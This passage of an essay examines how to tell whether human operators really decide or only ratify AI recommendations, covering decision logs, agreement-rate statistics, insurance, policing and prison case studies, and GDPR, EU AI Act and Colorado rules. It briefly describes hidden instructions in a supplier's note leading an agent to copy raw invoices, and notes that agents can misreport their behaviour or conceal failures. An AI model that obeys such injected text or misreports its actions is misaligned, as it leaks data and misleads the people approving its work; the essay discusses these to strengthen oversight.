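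The stored text is enough to reconstruct the human choice, because it is what the operator saw. An investigator who wants to know why the model recommended stopping can run it many times, if it still exists. If 97 of 100 runs recommend stopping, the original output was typical. If only 40 do, the patient lost her cover partly by chance, which the operator could not have seen from a single answer.

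### Flight recorders, health records and robots

Flight recorders are a good model in several ways. They run automatically, survive the accident and end up with investigators who don't work for the airline. But they soon overwrite old data with new. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives 17 to 25 hours as the typical recording length for a flight data recorder, and as little as 30 seconds for the equivalent in a car.

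A short recording loop suits crashes because everyone knows when one has happened, but the recording can still be lost. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet, which landed safely. Nobody stopped the cockpit voice recorder in time, and its two-hour loop erased the crew's conversation. A wrong approval may come to light much later. A tumour that a radiologist missed might not appear until the next screening, a year or more later. By then, a hospital that kept its logs only for the six-month minimum in EU law, cited in *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), could have deleted them.

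Electronic health records already come closer to what an investigator needs to reconstruct an approval. Their audit logs typically list who opened which part of a patient's chart and when, mainly so that hospitals can catch staff who look up neighbours or celebrities. Lawyers in malpractice cases use the same logs to establish whether a doctor opened a test result, though a logged click on "results" may not show which results were visible. The logs were not built to preserve an AI recommendation as the doctor saw it, so a hospital has to record that itself and link it to the log.

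In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for storing a robot's sensor readings, movements and control decisions. The team has also staged accidents to practise investigating them. In one, reported in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers interviewed the witnesses and compared their accounts with the logged data. Combining logs with interviews seems right for investigating an operator's approval too, but the logs would need to cover the operator in as much detail as the black box covers the machine.

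Engineers are also writing a general standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. National standards bodies voted until February 2026 on a full draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025). By June the standard had reached the final-draft stage but was not yet finalised, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). An undated online listing also labels it a final draft. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was open for public comment until 20 August (*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, 2026).

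VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the earlier ISO/IEC draft. Under that draft, systems would log events during routine operation, during automatic monitoring and when people intervene. The entries would have no fixed format but would include error details, times and, where privacy permits, user identities. An override is an intervention, but if a developer treats an approval as routine operation, the system could store the least information about approvals, which are the hardest choices to interpret.

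Other lists have the same gap. *ComplianceAtlas* requires the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. With those, an investigator could find the nursing-home case and learn what the AI recommended, but records A and B would look alike. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes more generally that a bare log may satisfy part of a duty to record events and still fail as evidence of human oversight.

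### When the agent writes the summary

Operators often approve an AI agent's action on the basis of the agent's own description. Mitchell and colleagues, in the paper on human oversight of agents discussed earlier, note that agents can misreport their behaviour, including by concealing failures. An honest description can be just as misleading if it covers only the next step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request is accurate and the auditor is an approved recipient, but the problem lies in how the agent made the file.

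Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 such requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A second group saw the user's original instruction and a statement of how the agent had built the file, taken from a separate recorder rather than from the agent. This group approved 24.2%. A third group saw the same facts as a log in order of time and approved 32.5%, which is too close to 24.2% to rule out chance with 20 people in each group. Having the facts probably mattered more than how the screen arranged them. The extra information also slightly lowered approval of legitimate requests, from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8%.

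An investigator who finds "approved: send file to auditor" therefore needs to know which of these screens the operator saw. If she saw only the short description, she couldn't have objected to the invoices. The record should keep the agent's summary and an independent account of the action separately, each labelled with its author, so that the investigator can compare them.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard that requires logs to record the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds the approver's authority, any modifications and the information the approver was shown. The information shown matters most for reconstructing the choice, and it is also the item that software can most easily replace with a tidy paraphrase.

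The approval also has to apply to the action that took place. Zhao describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's name, but the firm's authorisation server, which the agent doesn't control, has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The employee may have clicked "yes" to something, but nobody can establish what. For another email, the agent's log, the authorisation server and the mail gateway all record the same recipient and attachment hash.

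Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes that the approver sign the exact action with a cryptographic key she holds herself. If the agent later changes a detail of the action, such as the recipient, the signature no longer matches. This would prevent an agent without access to the key from inventing an approval or extending a real one to an action she didn't approve, but she could still sign without reading.

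Agents also act in long sequences, so investigators need a record of the steps before and after the approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that audit trails for agents must reconstruct an extended chain of decisions and actions. In the invoice example, the step that broke the user's rule came well before the one that needed approval.

### What recording costs

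A record detailed enough to reconstruct an operator's choice could also be used to monitor the operator all day. In aviation, the main US pilots' union has long opposed cockpit cameras, although investigators want them, and international rules restrict the use of cockpit recordings for purposes other than safety investigations. Hospitals and insurers could adopt a similar restriction that bars managers from browsing an operator's records and requires investigators to state a reason for opening them. The restriction can't be absolute, because a patient who lost her insurance cover may need the same records to challenge the decision.

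The evidence an operator opened, the display times and the operator's first judgement can distinguish record A from record B. Continuous mouse traces and eye tracking are far more intrusive and so far support only probabilistic guesses about what a person took in, so they should be used only in studies with volunteers.

Operators who expect someone to read the record will write for that reader. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had noticed a change in their organisation called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, chose flattering categories or falsified entries. In a milder version, a doctor may write "reviewed all relevant history" in every file to protect herself, and reviewers soon learn nothing from the phrase.

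Writing reasons also takes time away from deciding. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 200 approvals a day would take an hour and 40 minutes. The organisation could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, after the operator clicks but before the action takes effect. This would take her ten minutes a day, and she couldn't know in advance which approvals she would have to explain. However, a reason written after the click is more likely to be a rationalisation.

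Military records are harder to keep safely, because a complete record of a target approval would include satellite images, informants' reports and the limits of the sensors, all useful to an enemy. But if CNN's sources are right that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, such a record could establish who dismissed the warnings, when, and for how many targets at once. Secrecy is a poor reason not to keep the record, since the military can restrict who reads it. The military could also give each day's final hash to a court or a parliamentary committee without revealing any targets. If an inquiry later obtained the log, it could use the hashes to check that nobody had rewritten it. The military could still refuse to hand over the log, and the hashes wouldn't prove that every approval went into it.

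Saving every screen also puts the privacy of patients and applicants at risk, because it creates a second copy of their most sensitive data, often in a less protected system. An organisation can reduce the risk by storing a reference to each document and its hash instead of a copy, but it then has to preserve the version the operator saw. If a clinic later corrects a test result and keeps only the correction, the hash will show that the document changed, but nobody will be able to recover the result the operator saw.

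## What patterns across many decisions reveal

A single decision record shows one recommendation and one response, but not what the operator would have done with a different recommendation or a different patient. Thousands of records allow a rough comparison across recommendations and patients. If an operator approves wrong recommendations as readily as right ones, or approves more recommendations on busy days, that pattern is evidence about whether the operator is deciding or only approving, even if each entry looks normal.

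### What a high agreement rate means

The easiest pattern to compute is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final choice matches the recommendation. A rate near 100% may mean that operators only ratify recommendations, or that the operator and the AI separately reach the right answer from the same facts.

To tell these apart, an auditor needs to know how often the operator would agree without copying. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the AI is right 90% of the time, the operator alone is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

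0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78.

Now suppose they actually agree in 96% of cases. In a simple model, the operator copies the recommendation in a share c of cases and judges the rest herself, agreeing with 78% of those. Then

c + (1 − c) × 0.78 = 0.96,

so c is 0.18/0.22, or about 82%.

The assumption that the operator and the AI err independently is doubtful, because they usually read the same file and a misleading test result can lead both to the same mistake. The more their errors overlap, the more often they will agree without any copying.

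| Overlap between their errors | Agreement without copying | Share copied if they agree in 96% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| They never err on the same case | 75% | 84% |
| Independent errors | 78% | 82% |
| Many shared errors | 90% | 60% |
| The operator makes every error the AI makes | 95% | 20% |

Two judges with these accuracies can't agree more than 95% of the time without copying, so some must have taken place. The copied share could be anywhere from 20% to 84%, or zero if the operator were as accurate as the AI.

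The auditor therefore has to measure the expected agreement, for instance by giving operators a random sample of cases without the recommendation. A small sample leaves a lot of doubt. If 78 answers out of 100 match the AI's, the true rate is probably between 70% and 86%, which puts the copied share between 71% and 87%. (The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that compares agreement with what chance would produce. Chance is too low a baseline here, because competent people agree more often than that.)

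### Job centres, police stations and prisons

In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could accept or change the result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results. Most lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

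Belief in the profiles is unlikely to explain that agreement, since 44% of local job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work. The clerks also had some control over the result before it appeared, because they interviewed each person and matched the answers to options on a list. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have picked a different option, and the log would then show that she accepted the computer's result. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff did work around the algorithm without openly correcting it. A low override rate can therefore occur whether or not staff influenced the results.

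Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. Officials say officers accept its scores about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The same figure appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, an outside audit, and in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, which takes it from a 2014 study. All three figures may come from one old count. AlgorithmWatch mentions that officers can raise a score, but not whether they can lower one. If they can't, an officer who thinks a score is too high would still be counted as accepting it.

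The homicide figures are alarming, but they don't establish whether officers only ratified VioGén's scores. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with the system. A judicial review covered 98 of those killings, and The New York Times found that 55 of the women in it had been scored as negligible or low risk. (*AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) mistakenly gives this as 55 of 247.) A careful officer might have rated some of the same women as low risk. It would be more useful to know how often officers raised the score for women who later came to harm, compared with everyone else. If most of the 5% of scores that officers changed were for women in real danger, the officers were exercising judgement.

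The 95% figure predates Spain's 2025 reform of the system. Sanz Gallardo reports that VioGén 2 drops the "no risk" category and requires officers to gather more context in interviews.

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to inform decisions about parole and temporary release. Psychologists, social workers and other staff enter up to 43 items about an inmate, and staff called validators decide whether the resulting risk level fits. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes an official as saying that the tool's result matches the validators' "in 95% of cases, if not more".

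Here the assumption of independent errors is hopeless. The tool and the validators use the same information, and they are forecasting behaviour that nobody can predict well. In official data from 2014, RisCanvi rated 77% of the inmates who went on to reoffend as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who didn't as low. A critic calculated that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. Together, these figures imply that about 11% of the inmates reoffended and that the tool was right about 59% of them all. Two careful people could read the same record, both rate a man as high risk and both turn out to be wrong, without either copying the other. (One of the tool's creators told Euronews (2024) that it has changed substantially since 2015.)

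Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, describes it as about as accurate as human experts but more lenient. Similar accuracy could explain some agreement between them, but stricter experts working alone should still disagree with the tool fairly often, mostly in the stricter direction. If they match it 95% of the time, it has probably influenced their decisions.

Rare overrides also limit how much the validators can contribute. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites research finding that these assessments are most accurate when trained professionals can overrule the model. But validators who change one rating in 20 can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points, even if every change is right.

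### Three hundred thousand denials

Cigna uses software called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on a bill justifies the test or treatment. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a company doctor. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal spreadsheets that ProPublica said tracked how fast the doctors worked. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one recalled that signing 50 took "all of 10 seconds".

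The number of denials is strong evidence even without the timing. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. If she worked 320 hours and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds for each. She can't have read more than a small fraction of the files.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology that matches codes and involves no AI or algorithms. The company said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, takes place after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews. A doctor's office can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with a different diagnosis code.

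Even if Cigna is right that this isn't AI, the question is still whether its doctors decided. The 94% covers claims that software paid without involving a doctor, so it doesn't answer that question. It would help to know how many of the remaining claims the doctors approved, but that figure is missing. Cigna says its medical directors do review claims whose codes don't match, and it told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say they could reject claims without examining them.

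Cigna's best defence may be that a mismatched code usually settles the matter, so a doctor has little to add. That is an argument for letting the software deny claims openly. It also isn't always true. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test, but an independent doctor who read his records found the test medically necessary. Such appeals are a poor guide to the other denials, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so.

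### What happened when the scores were wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a better test than any agreement rate. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, which software computed from public records. For a while, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of those records, so staff saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did.

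This comes close to the definition of deciding, because the researchers could compare reports with the same displayed score but different evidence behind it. Where the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. If staff had only followed the score, the two rates would have been the same. The difference they noticed also seems to have been real, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

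Staff were less able to spot scores that were too high. They investigated reports with inflated scores less often only when the displayed score was in the highest band. The software marked the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. Staff investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those marked by mistake.

The comparison assumes that staff responded to evidence about the child. The same gap would appear if the fault mostly affected families with long records and staff investigated familiar names out of habit. The results may also not apply to other workplaces, because these operators took the calls themselves, could open the original records, and had learned the job before the score existed.

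Similar tests are possible wherever someone can recalculate old recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of human errors in Maryland sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

### Cut-offs, queues and new tools

Faults like Allegheny's are rare, but many scoring systems have cut-offs. Suppose a bank's software labels applicants "high risk" if they score 60 or more. Operators reject 31% of applicants who score 58, 32% of those who score 59 and 61% of those who score 60. An applicant at 60 is hardly riskier than one at 59, so the label probably accounts for about 28 of the 29 points in that jump.

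This assumes that only the label changes at the cut-off. In Allegheny, staff began to need a supervisor's approval at the same score where the mandatory label began, so a jump there could reflect the trouble of asking permission. Staff who enter the data can also push people over the cut-off, as the Polish clerks could have done. An unusual number of scores just above or below the cut-off suggests this may have happened.

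Some labels depend on a fact that would matter to the operator anyway. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) found more than 200 court rulings from 2024 that cite a ten-factor risk formula. The formula classes foreign prisoners without ties as high risk even if they have no other risk factors. Comparing them with Spanish prisoners wouldn't isolate the formula's influence, because a judge might worry about a lack of ties even without the formula.

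A cut-off also shows only what happens to borderline cases, while changes in workload affect every case. Suppose an operator overrides 8% of recommendations when 20 cases are waiting and 3% when 100 are. If the cases are alike, about five in every hundred busy-day approvals would have been overrides on a quiet day. Eticas reported something similar for VioGén in a text republished by the AI Incident Database. It said officers raise the score in 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. This describes how officers felt, rather than how many cases they had waiting.

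Busy days may also bring different cases. If violence increases over a holiday, police will have both more reports and more serious ones. A colleague's illness allows a fairer comparison because it lengthens the queue without changing which cases are in it. If a longer queue has no effect on overrides, though, the result is hard to interpret, because an operator who never overrides anything would show the same pattern.

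Researchers can also compare decisions before and after a tool is introduced. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar, did this for bail in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk assessment. In a 2018 study, she found that judges initially changed how they set bail, then drifted back towards their old habits. This comparison isolates the tool's effect only if nothing else changed, but the same law also made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk.

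The drift may mean that judges learned when to doubt the assessment, or that they stopped looking at it. A judge who goes back to setting the same bail whatever the file contains is neither ratifying nor deciding. Overrides are not necessarily an improvement, either. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones.

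An overall rate can completely hide a new tool's effect. Allegheny's staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the risk score was introduced, probably because the county could not afford to investigate more. Yet among reports that the software rated risky enough for mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

### Leaving the recommendation to chance

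An organisation that controls the software can create its own comparison by withholding the recommendation in a random tenth of cases, which would show how often operators agree with the AI without seeing its answer. It could also vary the recommendation at random, as Anthropic did with its coin flips. If operators say yes about half the time, measuring the recommendation's effect to within five percentage points takes about 770 cases in each group.

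Randomisation makes the cases comparable, but operators may still behave differently when the recommendation is missing. They may search harder because they know they are on their own. If they have relied on the AI for years, they may also have lost skill, so their unaided answers won't show how they would have decided if the AI had never been introduced. Like a replay, this comparison measures only the recommendation's influence, so detecting ratification still requires altered evidence or seeded errors.

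Random changes can also hurt people. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it would be unethical to study the effects of wrong child-welfare scores in a randomised field trial. One way to limit the harm would be to use only cases where two equally accurate models disagree about the same person, a problem known as model multiplicity. If nobody knows which model is right, showing either answer at random adds little risk. Researchers can also run the experiment outside the workplace. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) had participants predict whether released prisoners would reoffend, using a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. The participants' answers affected nobody's freedom, which also gave them less reason to be careful.

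### From the group to one case

Suppose tests have confirmed that the operator with the 96% agreement rate copies the AI's recommendation in 82% of her decisions. A patient whose claim she denied on the AI's recommendation asks whether anyone judged it. Every copied decision matches the recommendation, and 96% of her decisions match, so the chance that she copied this one is 82/96, or about 85%.

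That figure holds only when nothing else is known about the case. Suppose the operator opens the file in 90% of the cases she judges herself and 10% of those where she copies the recommendation. If the log shows that she opened this patient's file, the chance that she copied falls to 39%. If she didn't open it, the chance rises to 98%. Patterns across many cases are therefore most useful when combined with a good record of the individual case.

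Even if the operator copied the AI's recommendation, the result might have been the same. Her own judgement would have agreed with the AI in 78% of the copied cases, so copying changed only 18 results in every hundred. In about 11 of those the AI was right and she would have been wrong, and in about seven the reverse was true. The patient can be fairly confident that nobody judged her claim, but there is only about a 19% chance that the operator's own judgement would have led to a different answer.

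If the 82% is an average for a whole department, it is even weaker evidence about one case. Every operator may copy the AI's recommendations 82% of the time, or 82 out of 100 operators may always copy them while the other 18 never do. In the second kind of department, the patient mainly needs to know who handled her claim. Likewise, the encouraging results from Allegheny don't prove that anyone thought carefully about a particular call.

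A pattern can settle an individual case if it allows no exceptions. A doctor who signs 50 denials together after ten seconds hasn't assessed any of the files in that time. But someone still has to show that the case was in the batch. Six patients sued Cigna over its PxDx software in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. Cigna's medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a particular letter, and that no such letter existed for three of the six. The patients argued that Cigna routinely conceals its use of the software, but offered no evidence. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not reviewed those three patients' claims. They could still sue for the unpaid benefits, but not over the use of PxDx. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case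 is named. Two other patients were still pursuing the case in August 2026, when both sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to continue arguing until March 2027 over whether the suit can cover a whole class of patients.

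## What the law accepts as a human decision, and who must prove it

Three Cigna patients lost part of their case because they could not show that PxDx had reviewed their claims, and Cigna held the records. The organisation that employs an operator usually holds the evidence of what she did before approving a recommendation. An affected person who has to prove that nobody assessed their case will therefore usually fail. If the law instead makes the organisation prove that somebody did, a missing record counts against the organisation.

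### Article 22 and the token gesture

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person has explicitly consented. If "solely" were read literally, a lender could avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve".

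The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines finalised in 2018. The guidelines require human oversight to be meaningful rather than "just a token gesture", and to come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. That example describes ratifying almost exactly, but a competent clerk with full authority could meet the conditions by reading every file and still approve whatever the software recommends.

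The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles. This mattered in a Dutch case about Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its staff had examined each case before acting. An Amsterdam district court accepted this claim in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not proved that the staff's role was more than largely symbolic, though the court did not find that they had ignored the evidence. For example, Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, or that anyone had discussed the allegations with the drivers in person.

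Eight months later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would owe her an explanation, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

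Under the ruling, a court can look at the pattern of decisions instead of the individual clerk. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. As with Cigna's denials or RisCanvi's ratings, such a pattern can have an innocent explanation, because a careful clerk would also refuse most applicants who can't repay. A sudden jump in refusals at the bank's cut-off score would be better evidence that the score was deciding the outcome. The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly", so lenders and borrowers will have to argue about it case by case.

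### The British version

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations that describe what does or does not count as meaningful.

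The act moved "meaningful" from guidance into the statute, but it also made the word less important, because organisations can now lawfully make most solely automated decisions unless those decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. They have to tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she wants it. A British lender whose clerks only ratify therefore mostly owes its customers these safeguards, whereas a French lender in the same position may have no lawful basis for the decision.

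The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection says that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. It also tells organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the output, and why. If they routinely agree and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. This is a sensible way to use an agreement rate, as a reason to ask for the records. (The Commissioner's office consulted in 2026 on new guidance to match the act.)

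### What the AI Act records

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

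Article 14 requires that overseers be able to decide, but it doesn't require proof that they did so in a particular case. Its requirement that they be aware of automation bias is weak, since warnings did little to help Skitka's students.

The duties on logs have the same limit. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to automatically record, over their lifetime, events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after its sale and monitoring how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and users, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. None of these articles requires a record of what the operator saw, which evidence she opened, how long she took or what she thought before the output appeared.

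The one partial exception is systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified it. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. It matters that the checks are separate. If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, 4% get past both, but if the second simply follows the first, 20% do. The log doesn't have to show whether one checker saw the other's answer.

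None of these duties applies yet. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments that postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Colorado's presumption

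Colorado has gone furthest in deciding who must prove what. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, covers decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. The law's duties apply when an automated system's output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending.

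A person who gets an adverse result can ask for "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, enough information to understand the output, and authority to override the decision, and must consider the available primary evidence. The statute also requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output", which comes closer to prohibiting ratification than anything in the European texts.

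A company can test part of that requirement with its own figures. If one in ten contested decisions is wrong and a competent reviewer would catch half of those, she should reverse about 5% of the decisions she reviews. The chance that she would reverse none in 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A company with 60 reviews and no reversals should therefore find out what its reviewers are doing, although its original decisions may have been unusually good.

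The rules implementing the statute cover an earlier point, the original decision. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two candidate standards for material influence. Under Standard 1, almost any output the operator had seen would count unless its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An employer could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before the output became available. Under Standard 2, an output would count only if it was a substantial factor, and the employer could show that it was not with evidence of an independent review of other information. Industry groups such as SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, backed Standard 2.

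The attorney general adopted the final wording on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main passages. If the deployer (the organisation using the system) reviewed a score, rank or recommendation about a person "before or during the decision-making process", the rules presume that this output materially influenced the decision. To rebut the presumption, the deployer needs evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. This largely follows Standard 2.

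If the rebuttal succeeds, the law doesn't cover the system's use in that decision. If it fails, the employer hasn't broken the law, but it must send the rejected candidate an explanation that covers the system's role within 30 days and answer any request for more information within 15 days. If she asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". An employer can therefore comply by admitting that its staff ratified the recommendation and carrying out these duties. It risks breaking the law mainly if it claims that its staff decided, skips the duties and then can't prove the claim.

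The ban on AI in the later review prevents a second system from anchoring the reviewer, but the first system still can, because the reviewer needs to understand the original output and will presumably see it. An employer could avoid this by having the reviewer assess the file before looking at the score.

### What a hiring firm would need to show

Suppose a firm gets 300 applications for one job. Software ranks them, and a hiring manager sees the scores of the top 20. She reads those 20 applications, interviews six people and hires the one ranked second.

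The firm's position is weakest on the 280 applicants she never saw. The August draft applied the presumption to outputs that screen what reaches the decision-maker, and the statute lists "constraining" and "ranking" as forms of influence. Nobody reviewed these applicants, so the firm has no independent review to prove. SIFMA wanted the department to say that automatically sorting people for human review does not materially influence a decision. That argument might work for applicants whom a person then reviews, but not for those the sorting removes from view. The firm might have a defence if these 280 lacked a required licence, since the August draft accepted documented, consistently applied criteria as evidence under Standard 1.

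For the 14 people she read about but did not interview, and the five she interviewed and rejected, the firm can use the record of what she did. This table's requirements come from the adopted rules as Staney quotes them, and its evidence is illustrative.

| What the firm must show | Evidence that would help | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of substantial other information | Dated interview notes with details that are not in the software's summary | A ticked box marked "reviewed" |
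| The time reasonably necessary | Times at which she opened and closed each application | A policy allowing 15 minutes per candidate |
| Authority to conduct her own review | Earlier hires in which she passed over the software's favourite without asking permission | A job description |
| Expertise in the subject | Experience of the work the new employee will do | A course on using the software |

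If the log shows that she opened and closed all 14 applications in three minutes, she spent about 13 seconds on each, and the firm will struggle to show that she had or used the time to review them. If the firm has no log, it is hardly better off, because her recollection that she "always reads everything" is the kind of account that Anthropic's analysts and the estate agents gave in good faith.

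The rules also accept evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output. The firm rejected the top-ranked candidate, so it has good evidence in her case. This helps much less with the other rejected candidates, whose outcomes matched their rankings. A firm could also manufacture such evidence by occasionally rejecting the top-ranked candidate. As the example of the two operators with 200 cases showed, occasional overrides do not establish that an operator can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

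In a similar example from the rules, a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees the scores falls under the presumption, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. Staney quotes the employment law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

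The statute does not require the firm to keep the evidence it would need. The Colorado General Assembly requires deployers to keep records for three years, six times the European minimum, but its examples are software versions, changelogs and documentation of changes. Because of the presumption, however, firms that want to stay outside the law's scope have to record what their managers do.

A successful rebuttal shows that the operator looked at other information, which is some evidence that she decided, but it does not prove that the output had no effect. The analysts in Anthropic's coin-flip trial would probably have passed, since they worked through the data, knew the methods and had the final say. Yet the agent's preference moved their choices by 72 percentage points. A judgement recorded before the output appeared, as in Standard 1's example, would have tested that influence much more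 directly. An employer can presumably still offer such a judgement as evidence, but the passages Staney quotes do not mention one.

### Objections from both sides

The harshest business criticism came from Crenshaw (2026), who argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption in the October draft "conflates correlation with causation". That draft presumed that a tool had influenced a decision only if the outcome matched the tool's output. The presumption would therefore cover a reviewer who independently reached the same answer, and a more accurate tool would trigger it more often.

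The earlier example supports this. The operator and the AI agreed in 78 of 100 cases without any copying, and the draft would have presumed influence in all 78. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. The employer can easily record what its recruiter read, while a rejected candidate has no way to find out. The presumption is hardest on recruiters who assess every candidate carefully but write nothing down.

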